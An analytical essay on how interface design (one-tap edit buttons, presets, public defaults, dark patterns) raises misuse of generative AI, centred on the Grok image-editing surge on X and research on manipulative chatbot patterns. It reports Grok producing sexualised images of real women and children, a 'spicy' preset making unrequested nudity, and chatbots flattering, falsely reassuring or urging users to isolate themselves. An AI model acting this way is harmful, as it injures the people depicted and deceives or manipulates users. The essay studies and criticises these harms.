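# How product design steers people into harmful uses of generative AI

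## How a product's design can change how often people misuse it

Generative AI models produce text, images, sound or video in response to instructions. Most people use them through a product with text boxes, buttons, menus and notifications. The arrangement of those parts affects what people do with the model, including how often they use it to harm others or are harmed themselves.

Two companies could offer the same photo-editing model in different products. If the first puts it behind a text box on its own website, someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has to find the site, save a photo of her, upload it, write a request that isn't blocked, and then post the result somewhere else. If the second puts it behind an edit button on every photo in a social network, the photo is already on the screen and the result can go straight to an audience. More people would probably try to misuse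 the second product, even though the model is the same.

The social network X added such a button for its chatbot Grok in late December 2025 (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) divides the older way of making and sharing these images into four steps: acquire a tool, obtain a photo of the target, generate the image in private, and distribute it on a public channel. Each step takes the user some effort. On X, people call up Grok inside a public thread, so generating an image also posts it, which reduces the four steps to one.

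### The parts of a product

The model is the trained system that turns an instruction into an output. The interface is everything between the model and the user, including buttons, menus, suggested prompts, notifications and sharing tools. A default is the setting or behaviour that applies unless the user changes it, such as whether a new image is public or private. A preset is a ready-made option that replaces a written instruction, such as a named visual style.

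Designers can also change how easy an action is. A nudge changes behaviour through the way a product presents its options, without removing any of them or changing their price much. Friction is an added step, delay, cost or warning that makes an action harder or slower. A warning screen can be both, because it adds a step but leaves the option open. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) surveys designs that deliberately interrupt users, most of which ask the user to contribute something, restrict access, or change the system's output. For example, a homework chatbot could ask for the student's own attempt, impose a wait, or give a hint instead of the answer.

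An affordance is an action that a design makes possible and, to some degree, encourages or discourages. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) gives the example of a chair, whose shape and stability, combined with human bodies and customs, make sitting the natural thing to do. The affordance lies in the relation between chair and sitter, so the same object can have different affordances for different people. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia, 2024) distinguishes affordances from features and outcomes. A button on a website is a feature, the suggestion that one can click it is an affordance, and a submitted form is an outcome. Similarly, an edit button is a feature, the ease of altering a stranger's photo is an affordance, and a faked nude is an outcome that most people who see the button will never produce.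 The sociologist Jenny Davis writes that features "shape, but do not determine" what a technology does.

Harmful use can injure someone other than the user, as a faked nude does. The user usually wants that result, and the victim may never have touched the product. Harmful use can also injure the user, as when a person comes to depend on a companion chatbot (one presented as a friend or partner) or a student has AI do the thinking that an exercise is meant to train. These users rarely intend to harm themselves, and each reply they receive may look harmless on its own.

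### How hard a design pushes

Saying that a button "affords" editing doesn't specify how strongly it steers people to edit. Davis addressed this in a 2015 post on the blog The Society Pages, after a student asked how a wooden privacy fence differs from a rope around a property. Both keep people out, but with different degrees of force. Davis described those degrees with four verbs: request, demand, allow and encourage. In *Theorizing Affordances*, Davis and Chouinard (2016) added discourage and refuse to complete the scale of six. The verbs are shorthand for the pressure a design puts on a person and don't imply that the object has intentions.

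Requests and demands come before the user acts. Kozlowska (2021) explains in *How Artifacts Afford*, a summary of Davis's book of the same name, that encouragement, discouragement and refusal respond to an action the user has begun. "Allow" is the neutral case. The examples below all come from an imagined photo-editing product.

| Step | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A push that the user can easily ignore | A line under a photo reads "Try changing the outfit" |
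| Demand | A condition of using the product | The editor opens only after the user signs in |
| Encourage | The design makes an action easy and appealing | Every photo carries an edit button with one-tap styles |
| Discourage | The action stays possible but becomes harder | A warning and a short wait precede any edit of a real face |
| Refuse | The design blocks the action | The system rejects requests to undress a person |
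| Allow | The design permits the action without promoting it | A blank text box accepts any wording |

The same feature can allow a use for one person and discourage it for another. In an interview, *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford* (Laddapong, 2021), Davis names three conditions that determine this: what a person knows about the technology's functions, how skilled they are at operating it, and how far their social surroundings support their using it. A blank text box allows someone who is good at wording requests to make a sexualised edit, but in practice discourages someone who is not. A one-tap button removes the need for that skill, so if it raises misuse, much of the rise should come from people with little skill or patience.

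Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, applied the six verbs to ChatGPT's feedback tools. The interface demanded that users have a conversation before giving feedback, encouraged thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, discouraged discussion among users and refused later changes to a rating. Of 526 survey respondents, 76% had used the thumbs ratings and 29% had written a comment. OpenAI had asked for reports of harmful outputs when it launched ChatGPT, but among respondents who wrote comments, social or ethical concern was the least common of the listed motives. The respondents were not representative of ChatGPT users in general and were not randomly assigned to different interfaces, so the results are consistent with the idea that people do more of what a design makes easy but do not prove it.

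### Counting harmful outputs

A simple product of three factors keeps the effects of model and interface apart:

**harmful outputs = people reached × attempts per person × compliance rate**

"People reached" means everyone shown the feature. "Attempts per person" is an average over that group, including the great majority who never try anything harmful. The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that the system carries out. Guardrails, meaning the rules, filters and training that make a system refuse, mainly affect the compliance rate, while the interface mainly affects the other two factors.

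Suppose an image model behind a text box reaches 1,000,000 people (the figures here are invented). If 0.1% of them make one harmful request each and the system complies with 10% of those requests, it produces 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.10 = 100 harmful outputs. The company then improves its guardrails and halves compliance to 5%. In the same month it adds an edit button, and the share of people who make a harmful request rises to 1%. The product now produces 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 500 harmful outputs, five times as many as before, even though the model is safer. To get back to 100, the company would have to cut compliance to 1%.

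A tester who sends the model a fixed list of harmful requests and counts the refusals measures only the compliance rate, so they would report this month as an improvement. According to *Safe for Whom?* (2025), most safety evaluations work roughly this way, on isolated prompts and replies. Even the compliance rate holds only for the requests on the list, and a new interface may change what people ask for.

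The factors also affect one another. A refusal may lead a user to give up or to try again, and with a "regenerate" button, trying again takes almost no effort. If each try has an independent 5% chance of producing a harmful image, twenty tries have a 64% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Whether misuse has gone up or down depends on how it is measured. A misuse rate is the number of harmful uses divided by a base, such as outputs, users or days, and the choice of base can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the invented company responds to the 500 images by limiting the button to 100,000 paying subscribers. Fifty of them make 80 harmful requests each. If 5% of those requests still succeed, the result is 200 harmful outputs.

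| Hypothetical stage | Harmful outputs | All outputs | Harmful share of outputs | Share of people who attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text box | 100 | 200,000 | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Edit button, better guardrails | 500 | 2,000,000 | 0.025% | 1% |
| Edit button for subscribers only | 200 | 200,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% |

When the button arrives, the number of harmful images rises fivefold, but their share of all outputs halves because ordinary edits grow even faster. After the paywall, the number falls but the share of outputs quadruples. Compared with the original text box, the final stage has twice as many harmful images, but the share of people trying to make them is half as large. A company could truthfully describe any of these changes as progress by choosing which measure to report.

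Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026, after X had restricted the image tools. They confirmed 1,526 in which a user asked for sexualised imagery of a real person and Grok supplied it. These made up 3.05% of the 50,041 conversations with a generated image that they could analyse, and about 0.07% of all those collected. They came from 839 users, or 4.2% of those who requested images. The analysis covered only conversations in which Grok produced an image, so it leaves out most refusals and can't show how often Grok complied with such requests.

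For images and other material that can circulate, the harm to the victim also depends on how many people see each output. In the hypothetical, if one in ten of the 100 text-box images gets out and 50 people see each of those, there are 500 viewings. If all 500 button images appear as public replies and 200 people see each, there are 100,000 viewings. The button then produces five times as many images but 200 times as many viewings.

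The formula works less well for harm to the user. People don't attempt to become dependent on a companion chatbot, and they may never make a forbidden request that a guardrail could refuse. It makes more sense to measure this harm by days of heavy use, or by the number of users whose sleep or schoolwork suffers, than by outputs.

### Would they have done it anyway?

One objection is that people who intend harm will keep looking until they find a tool. If the edit button is removed, they will turn to a nudification tool (software that turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexualised image) or run a freely downloadable model at home. On this view, design determines where the harm happens but has little effect on how much there is.

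Research on committed producers supports the view. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, identified 24,105 sexual fakes on a request board of the anonymous forum 4chan. Open models without guardrails dominated production, and a small core of active providers, the busiest of whom supplied 780 items, sustained the board. Changing a mainstream product's interface would not reach these people. But the study also contains evidence for the other side. People who are not celebrities made up 55.8% of targets, against 4.7% in earlier studies, and Cui and colleagues attribute the shift partly to falling technical barriers. Some of the gap may instead arise because earlier research drew heavily on MrDeepfakes, a site that accepted only celebrity targets.

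Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested displacement more directly in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*. In April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI fakes. MrDeepfakes shut down a week later. For three other sites, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro forecast how much posting the deepfake section would otherwise have had. They used a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other pornographic subforums that had closely tracked the deepfake section beforehand. Actual posting exceeded the forecast by about 737 posts a week on one site and 3,294 on 4chan. They repeated the calculation for each unrelated subforum, and in both cases the deepfake section deviated more from its forecast than any of those subforums did.

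So closing one venue did not end the activity, but the study is weaker evidence of how much of it moved. On the first of those sites, the rise began before the House vote, and a British enforcement deadline fell in the same period. The "newly active" contributors had not posted in the previous two months, so they could have been migrants from MrDeepfakes or complete beginners. Users of a deepfake forum have also already shown that they will go to some trouble, so we can infer little from their persistence about a person who sees an edit button under a classmate's photo and has never looked for such a tool.

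The dispute is about how many people of that kind exist. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to state it, although the paper is concerned with large-scale attacks. It counts a system's contribution as the risk with it minus the risk without it, and assumes that people differ in how much time they will spend on an attempt. Let W(t) be the share of people willing to spend at least t minutes on making a harmful image. If a button cuts the effort from 60 minutes to one, the share who try grows by W(1) − W(60). The determined-user view implies that this difference is close to zero, because anyone willing to try at all would spend an hour on it. In the hypothetical above, W(60) is 0.1% and W(1) is 1%, so the button adds 9,000 people out of a million. A button can also give people the idea, which raises W itself.

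Suicide prevention researchers have dealt with a similar objection for decades, and their findings are mixed. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, a systematic review, examined 13 places that had made one common means less dangerous. Deaths by that means fell in all of them. Deaths by other means rose in eight, stayed level in three and fell in two. *Trends in solids/liquids poisoning suicide rates in Taiwan* found no compensating rise in Taiwan between 1983 and 1993, but it also describes a reanalysis of the best-known British case, which found that deaths by other means partly offset the gain among women and younger men. A person in crisis is a poor model for someone who wants to humiliate a classmate, but in both settings the amount of substitution can vary and has to be measured case by case.

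For generative AI, that means measuring how many attempts come from people who would not otherwise have tried, and how many are displacement, replacing attempts that the same people would have made elsewhere. To measure the first, a company could show the edit button to a random half of its users and count harmful requests in each half, with a separate count for accounts that had never made one before. Measuring displacement requires figures from nudification sites, forums and rival products over the same weeks. If 300 of the 400 extra images in the hypothetical replaced images that the same people would have made elsewhere, the button's net addition is 100. An equal fall elsewhere would favour the determined-user view, while new attempts with no such fall would count heavily against it.

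Public data give only a partial picture of how people misuse Grok. Fontana and colleagues identified 839 users, of whom 170 made repeat requests and accounted for 56.2% of the cases. The other 669 appeared only once. This suggests a persistent core and many casual users, but the researchers saw only a sample of conversations, so some of those who appeared once may have been regulars. Public posts also don't show what people do in private. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that X's January restrictions on Grok's public account did not extend to Grok's app and website, where users could still make sexual content privately. X's internal records would show much more. In late 2025, Fontana and colleagues applied under the European Union's Digital Services Act for access to X's public data on Grok, and X refused.

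## Dark patterns: the catalogues and what experiments show

Long before chatbots, websites and apps used what researchers call dark patterns, which are interface designs that lead users to act against their own interests or intentions. Experiments on dark patterns give some of the clearest evidence that small changes to a screen alter what people do. The research is less useful when the person harmed is not the user, because most of the catalogued patterns work by tricking users or wearing them down.

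### From shopping carts to chatbots

The designer Harry Brignull introduced the term "dark patterns" in 2010, on a website that listed 12 types of trick that "make you do things that you didn't mean to". One was confirmshaming, in which the button for refusing an offer reads something like "No thanks, I prefer to pay full price". *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021) traces how academics built on the list. Gray and colleagues collected examples that Twitter users had posted and in 2018 reorganised Brignull's types into five broader strategies.

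| Strategy | What the design does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nagging | Interrupts the user again and again with an unrelated request | An app asks every few days for permission to send notifications |
| Obstruction | Makes a choice the company dislikes harder than it needs to be | A HuffPost cookie banner accepted tracking in one click but put refusal behind seven screens |
| Sneaking | Hides or delays information the user would want | A one-time offer turns out to be a recurring subscription |
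| Interface interference | Makes one option more prominent than another | "Accept" is a large bright button and "Decline" is small grey text |
| Forced action | Requires something extra before the user can proceed | A shop won't open an account without consent to marketing emails |

In 2019 Mathur and colleagues used automated software to search about 11,000 shopping sites and found roughly 1,800 dark patterns. More than 40% of the countdown timers they found either restarted when they ran out or had no bearing on the advertised offer. They also proposed a set of attributes that dark patterns share, which *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* extends and sorts into two mechanisms. Some patterns change the user's choices, for instance by making one option take more work. Others, such as fake timers, change the information the user has, by misleading them or holding something back. An edit button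 under a stranger's photo would belong in the first group, since it makes an action easier without telling the user anything false.

Researchers don't agree on what makes a pattern dark. Of the 19 definitions that *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* compares, eight involve the designer's intent and only four involve harm to users. Some authors' examples don't fit their own definitions. Gray and colleagues defined dark patterns as "deceptive functionality" but included nagging, which is annoying precisely because the user can see it.

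Many of the old patterns also appear in chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a study of ChatGPT in which users who wanted to keep their conversations out of future training had to either give up their chat history or find a request form hidden in a help page, as the product worked at the time. None of the participants found the form. Chatbots can also steer people through what they write, for example by flattering them, and a catalogue of buttons and menus doesn't cover that.

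### Thirty-seven patterns for chatbots

Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) set out to fill that gap in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit. They began with the dark patterns that other researchers had named in websites, games, robots and other technologies, and kept those that could apply to a chatbot. They then worked out how each might appear in conversation, looked for early examples in current products, and sorted the resulting 37 patterns into five groups.

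Nine of the dark patterns concern data and memory, such as saving every conversation by default. Eight mislead the user, as when the companion app Replika advertised "a companion that truly cares". Four keep people using the product longer than they meant to, for example by rewarding them for logging in on consecutive days. Seven create a false social or emotional connection, for example by trying to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye. The last nine push people to spend money. In one reported case, Replika sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that could be viewed only with a paid upgrade.

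Joshi and colleagues started from patterns in other technologies, so their list of 37 includes patterns that are possible in chatbots but not necessarily in use. They describe the effects on users as "hypothetical". They say nobody has yet observed a chatbot charging users to avoid losing something they already have, which is one of the patterns. They also have no evidence that companies deliberately target users at vulnerable moments.

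The observed examples also vary in strength. Joshi and colleagues told Meta's chatbot that they had a secret, and it replied "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul". That was false reassurance, because company staff and contractors may read conversations. Their example of pressing users for personal data is much weaker. When they asked ChatGPT and Claude about furniture, both asked for the room's dimensions and the budget, which a furniture shop would also ask for. Joshi and colleagues accept that such questions can help and worry mainly about persistent ones. Whether the questions harm anyone depends on what the company does with the answers, and a screenshot can't show that.

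Two years earlier, Ibrahim and colleagues had reviewed research on AI interfaces to find out what kinds of harmful design it described. After screening, they kept 17 of the 295 records their search returned, and they added ten from other sources. Only seven of the 27 articles dealt with conversational systems, while 12 were about recommendation systems such as social media feeds. The review has four themes: traditional dark patterns, human-like cues, explanations that mislead or are missing, and a lack of friction.

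The human-like cues include names, faces, emotional language and what people hear about a system before they use it. In one reviewed experiment, researchers described an AI's motives to participants as good, evil or neutral. The description changed how people saw and interacted with the system, although everyone used the same model. Joshi and colleagues include much of this in their group on false connection.

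The two works differ more on friction. Joshi and colleagues list "Reduced Friction" as a pattern in which a design makes one path easier than another. Their example is a ChatGPT reminder to take a break, where "Keep chatting" is a large black button and the way out is a line of plain text reading "This was helpful". Ibrahim and colleagues say ease can be a hazard even when the product hides no alternative, because people who can act instantly tend to act on impulse. This broader idea fits one-tap photo editing much better, but almost every popular feature makes something easier, so a lack of friction alone can't distinguish a harmful design from a good one.

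*Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, a 2026 workshop paper by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, gives a more specialised list for companion chatbots. It covers designs that exploit the impulse to form and look after relationships so that the user serves the product's interests. The seven types are baiting users into arguments, isolating them from other people, manufacturing intimacy, endlessly coaxing them to continue, soliciting care, validating them excessively, and gaslighting, which means making them doubt their own thoughts. One person described arguments with a companion that used up the free message limit, after which continuing cost money.

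The examples come from interviews and diaries of people in romantic relationships with AI, the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and conversations in which a researcher probed characters on the site Character.AI. So unlike some of the 37 patterns, these seven all appeared in real conversations. But the people in romantic relationships chose which chat logs to share, and the researcher on Character.AI was looking for problems. Hiniker and colleagues present the types as a starting set and don't estimate how common each is.

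### How much the patterns change behaviour

A catalogue of dark patterns doesn't measure how many people each one affects. The best-known attempt to measure this is Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). The researchers told a representative sample of American consumers that they now had an identity theft protection plan, and randomly varied how hard it was to decline. The control group could accept or decline on the first screen. In the mild version, that screen offered "Accept and continue (recommended)" or "Other options", so refusing took extra steps. In the aggressive version, people who tried to refuse also had to sit through screens of information about identity theft, with a countdown before they could move on. At the end, the researchers told participants that the plan was fictitious.

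In slides for California's privacy regulator, Strahilevitz (2022) reports that 11% of the control group accepted the plan, compared with 26% of the mild group and 42% of the aggressive group. If everyone who abandoned the survey instead of answering counts as a refusal, the figures for the two dark-pattern groups fall to 25% and 37%. Even then, the mild version adds 140 acceptances for every 1,000 people who see it. Because people were randomly assigned to the groups, the increase was caused by the screens rather than by differences between the groups.

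The aggressive version got more people to accept but provoked a backlash, which the mild version largely avoided. A company that cares about its reputation might therefore do better with the mild version. Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild version.

These ratios don't show that a well-placed button would double or quadruple misuse of generative AI. The experiment's participants already had the plan and had to make an effort to get rid of it, so the company benefited when they did nothing. Someone who makes a fake nude has to act, even if it takes only one tap, and most people have moral objections to it that they don't have to an insurance offer. Inertia would matter more once the image exists. If the product posts every new image publicly by default, a user who does nothing exposes the victim to an audience.

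The Luguri and Strahilevitz experiment also used screens and buttons, and a pattern made of words may be harder to spot. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, presented at the CHI conference in 2026, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice such patterns in a chatbot's replies. They interviewed 34 regular users of language models, aged 18 to 29. Each participant read 11 short scenarios, each with two replies to the same request, only one of which contained a dark pattern. The interviewer then asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

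Participants recognized some patterns far more often than others. Of the 34, 31 noticed when a chatbot simulated sexual intimacy with a 14-year-old, and 31 noticed when it inserted product recommendations into advice about sleep. Only 19 noticed padding that prolonged the exchange, 17 noticed excessive flattery, and 15 saw a problem when a reply drew on training material without disclosing its source. People who rated their own understanding of AI highly were not consistently better at recognizing the patterns.

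Participants tended to miss a dark pattern when it resembled ordinary chatbot politeness or when they were concentrating on the task. In one scenario, a user said they had stopped taking their medication, and the reply praised their courage. One participant found the reply "heart-warming". A minority accepted or even preferred replies they had recognised as manipulative, because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining.

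People probably recognize dark patterns less often outside the study. Shi and colleagues did not tell participants that one reply in each pair contained a dark pattern, but they asked about manipulation after every pair. When a participant saw nothing wrong, the interviewer explained the pattern before moving on, so most participants must have worked out what the study was about well before the eleventh scenario. Real users also have no clean reply to compare with the one they see. Participants judged invented conversations, so the study measures what people notice, not whether flattery changes what they do.

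### When the victim is someone else

Most definitions of a dark pattern describe a design that subverts the user's intentions or preferences. They would leave out a product that lets a student make a fake nude of a classmate with a single tap, because the student wanted that result and wasn't tricked. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that dark-pattern research treats harm as "user-centric", and their own model for assessing interfaces, DECAI, also aims mainly to reduce harm to the user. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* considers effects on society too, but it reports that researchers have mainly been concerned with the individual user's welfare.

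Many of the catalogued mechanisms still apply. The table compares some designs with the nearest entries among the 37 patterns. The image-editing examples are hypothetical, but the character feature exists on Character.AI.

| Design | Nearest entry | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| New images are public unless the user changes a setting | Bad Defaults | The mechanism fits, but the entry is about settings that cost the user something, and here the person in the photo pays |
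| An edit button appears under every photo | Reduced Friction | The ease fits, but the entry is about pushing users away from an option they might prefer |
| Typing a celebrity's name produces a character with a matching photo and voice | Impersonation | The entry covers users who become attached to the character, but not the person whose identity it copies |
| A chatbot collects the user's contacts | Address Book Leeching | Good fit, since the entry already recognises that other people lose privacy |
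| A ready-made style undresses the person in a photo | None | The user gets exactly what the label promises |

As the contacts example suggests, this research does cover some harms to third parties. Brignull's original list included "friend spam", in which a product sends messages to a user's contacts. But in both cases the product also misleads its user, so a rule that protected the user would also protect the contacts. Such a rule wouldn't protect third parties when the user wants the harm.

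Hiniker and colleagues quote one companion chatbot that offered to help a user "convince your parents to leave town for a bit" and another that supplied wording for cutting off contact with someone. They count these as harms to the user, who loses support, but the parents and the person cut off lose something too. An audit of Facebook's recommendation algorithm, included in Ibrahim and colleagues' review, found that people acting on reflex discriminated against other groups more than their stated preferences would suggest, and that the algorithm learned to do the same.

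Perhaps the clearest case involves users with no bad intentions. *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents*, Zinke-Wehlmann's review of 28 studies, describes an experiment by Krauß and colleagues in which people used neutral requests to generate websites with language models. Every site nonetheless contained at least one deceptive design, such as a hidden opt-out or a warning that the visitor might miss a deal, and the models didn't alert the people using them. These designs manipulate the site's visitors, so the person who asked for the site may be perfectly happy with it.

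One defence of the existing catalogues is that many users who harm others also act against their own interests. A teenager who impulsively taps an undressing button on a classmate's photo may regret it within the hour and may face expulsion or prosecution. The design works like a dark pattern on that teenager, who would benefit from a delay or a warning. This defence has some merit, particularly if many misusers are casual ones, as Fontana and colleagues' figures on Grok suggest. But it justifies protecting the classmate only if the teenager regrets making the image or is caught, although the classmate's injury is the same either way.

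A catalogue that covered these cases would have to distinguish the person harmed from the user and drop the requirement that someone be deceived. It would then need another test, most obviously whether the design increases harmful attempts or spreads their results more widely. This is harder to judge than deception. A reviewer can often tell from a screenshot that a countdown timer misleads people, but not how many users would have left a classmate's photo alone without the edit button.

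### Whether intent matters

Unlike an edit button, a chatbot's flattery may not be a deliberate design choice. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of replies, and raters tend to prefer agreeable ones, so the training rewards agreement and the finished model may flatter users. Zinke-Wehlmann summarises work by Carroll and colleagues (2023) that identifies two routes to unintended manipulation. The training objective may reward it, as a target for engagement could, or the model may imitate manipulative text in its training data. The websites in Krauß and colleagues' experiment seem to result from the second route, since the web is full of dark patterns to copy.

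There are good reasons to keep intent in the definition. Calling a design "dark" accuses somebody, and it seems unfair to use the same word for a swindle and an accident. Without intent, the category can also grow to include any fault that misleads people. Joshi and colleagues list hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), while conceding that these "may be a technical issue rather than an intentional choice". A made-up citation can do real damage, but it doesn't obviously steer the user towards anything the company wants.

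Ibrahim and colleagues and Shi and colleagues take the opposite view, that a dark pattern need not be intentional. A design can harm people whatever the designer intended. Outsiders can rarely establish intent, and with a language model it may be spread across training data, human ratings and many separate decisions. A definition that required proof of intent would exclude much of what chatbots do to their users. Tests such as the benchmark DarkBench avoid the problem by scoring only the text of models' replies.

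This second view is more convincing for counting harm, because an unplanned pattern can injure as many people as a planned one. Intent matters more for blame, and it can change over time. A company may not know that its first model flatters people into bad decisions, but if it releases the next model unchanged after users complain or its own tests show the problem, it has decided to leave the problem in place. Joshi and colleagues add that the patterns differ between platforms, which suggests that companies' design choices matter even when the model produces the wording. If a rival's chatbot lacks a pattern, it is harder to call that pattern an unavoidable result of the technology.

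A pattern's origin also affects how easily a company can fix it. A company can quickly remove a button or change a default, but Joshi and colleagues warn that a tendency that comes from training may persist even when a company tries to correct it.

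## One-tap features, presets and default settings

A product can increase misuse simply by making it easier, without deceiving its users. Ready-made features reduce the skill a person needs, the effort the task takes, and the discomfort and risk of putting a harmful aim into words.

### What a ready-made feature removes

Before image models, making a convincing fake nude took practice with photo-editing software. Image models remove most of that need, but users still have to know how to word a request so that the result looks good. A preset removes that requirement, and a button under the photo reduces the effort further by cutting several steps.

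Someone who types a request to undress a classmate has to state what they are doing, which gives a filter text to check and may later serve as evidence. With a preset, the company has already written the instruction, and the user only picks a label. A filter that reads only what users type can't detect the request, so the company has to check the finished picture instead.

From August 2025, Grok Imagine, the image and video generator of Elon Musk's company xAI, let users turn a still picture into a short video using one of several preset modes, including one named "spicy". Jess Weatherbed, a reporter for The Verge, tried it that month on generated pictures of Taylor Swift and got a topless video without having asked for nudity. One test can't show how often this happened, but it shows that the preset could produce sexual content that the user hadn't requested in writing.

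Grok's edit button on X left more for the user to do. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reports that an icon appeared when the user hovered over a picture, and clicking it opened a text box for describing the change. The button reduced the effort and skill needed, but the user still had to type the request.

The tool's location mattered too. Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026 for *Grok Unleashed*, a report by the European non-profit AI Forensics. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the person using Grok had not written the original post. An image made in a reply appears before the original poster's audience, which may include friends and colleagues. Everyone who sees the image also sees the request that produced it and can copy the wording.

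### How the Grok episode unfolded

Grok could edit other people's photos long before the edit button drew attention. X's mobile app had offered the function since at least April 2025, in a menu that opened when the user pressed and held a picture, according to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025). In May, Newcombe reported for the technology site Gizmodo that users were asking Grok, in replies to women's photos, for versions showing the women in lingerie or bikinis, and Grok was providing them. Dozens of users appeared to be doing this, though Grok refused requests for full nudity.

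By 24 December, X's website had an editing button that appeared when users hovered over an image, and users were already complaining about it. X had switched it on for every image. It did not notify the people in the photos of edits or let them opt out, and Roboin could only suggest that they use their profiles to ask others not to edit their pictures. Some users uploaded pictures as GIFs, on which the button didn't appear. On 25 December, Musk promoted the feature with a video in which a user added two children to a photo of a couple.

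On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini and one of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it. Conger and colleagues date the surge in interest to that day. Users flooded Grok's public account with requests to undress women and children in photos, and Grok posted the results.

On 8 or 9 January (reports differ), X began letting only paying subscribers request images in replies. On 14 January it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* adds that X separately restricted generating new pictures of real people in such clothing, but only where those pictures were illegal.

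The first restriction left most routes to Grok's image tools open. A day after it took effect, Hart (2026) reported in *No, Grok hasn’t paywalled its deepfake image feature* that free users could still reach the tools in several other ways.

| Route to Grok's image tools | In use by | What the user supplied | Where the image appeared | After the limit of 8–9 January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply tagging Grok's account | May 2025 | A written request | Usually in the public thread | Subscribers only |
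| Press-and-hold menu in X's app | April 2025 | A written request | Out of the public feed unless shared | Free |
| Edit button on X's website | 24 December 2025 | A written request | Out of the public feed unless shared | Free |
| Grok's own app and website | August 2025 (the "spicy" preset) | A written request or a preset | Out of the public feed unless shared | Free |

### What the counts measured

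Conger and colleagues, writing in The New York Times, used data from the analytics company Tweet Binder to count the images that Grok's account posted. The account posted 311,762 in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about a 14-fold rise.

To estimate how many were sexualised, the Times ran two AI models over 525,000 images posted from 1 to 7 January. One model identified images of women and the other classified images as sexual or not. Reporters checked a selection by hand. Their conservative estimate was 41%, or 1.8 million images over the nine days.

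The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, used a broader definition and a smaller sample. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in the 11 days from 29 December. Its definition covered photorealistic images of people in sexual positions, in underwear or swimwear, or with sexual fluids, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. With the help of an AI tool, CCDH classed 12,995 of the 20,000 images (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Of these, 101 probably showed children.

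Each image in the sample represents about 231 in the total, so CCDH scaled the 101 sexualised images of children in the sample up to 23,338. This estimate is fairly uncertain because such images were rare in the sample. The typical random error in a count like this is about its square root, here 10, and a 95% range extends about twice that on either side. That gives a range of about 81 to 121 images in the sample, or roughly 19,000 to 28,000 in the total. The random error in the 65% figure is less than one percentage point either way.

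Errors in judging the images may affect the estimate more than chance does. Bouchaud's sample was also 20,000 images, from a window that began and ended earlier. Google's Gemini model classified about 2% of them as showing people aged 18 or under, and a manual check of those found 30 girls or young women in minimal attire. Scaling up 30 images in the same way would give about 7,000, compared with CCDH's 23,000. Random error can't plausibly account for that gap. The different dates may explain part of it, and so may the definitions, since CCDH also counted poses and fluids. But age is hard to judge from a picture, and the 23,000 figure is best treated as an estimate that depends on who judged the images.

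Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a third count, which gives a check on the overall scale. The researcher Genevieve Oh examined 24 hours of posts in early January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, which is about 161,000 a day.

| Source of the count | Period | What counted | Share of images | Average per day |
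|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December–8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 200,000 |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | 273,000 |
| Oh, in Bloomberg | One day in early January | Suggestive or "nudifying" images | Not given | 161,000 |
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% | Not given |

The three daily figures use different definitions but are close enough to make a gross error in the scale unlikely. However, none is a count of victims. CCDH didn't look at the requests, so its total includes people invented from a written description. It also includes people who edited pictures of themselves. Indicator's *Grok’s mass undressing event isn’t an aberration. It’s the new normal* reported in January that a sizeable part of the visible feed seemed to come from adult content creators who had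 Grok undress their own photos to get attention.

### Whether the edit button caused the surge

Complaints and Musk's own promotion show that the new editing button was on X's website by 24 or 25 December. South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* gives a later launch date of 29 December, two days before the surge. Fatimah and other reporters connected the flood of images with the button, but it was already live for at least six of the nine days in the Times's "before" period. The 14-fold rise compares the days before and after Musk's bikini post, so it does not isolate the effect of introducing the button.

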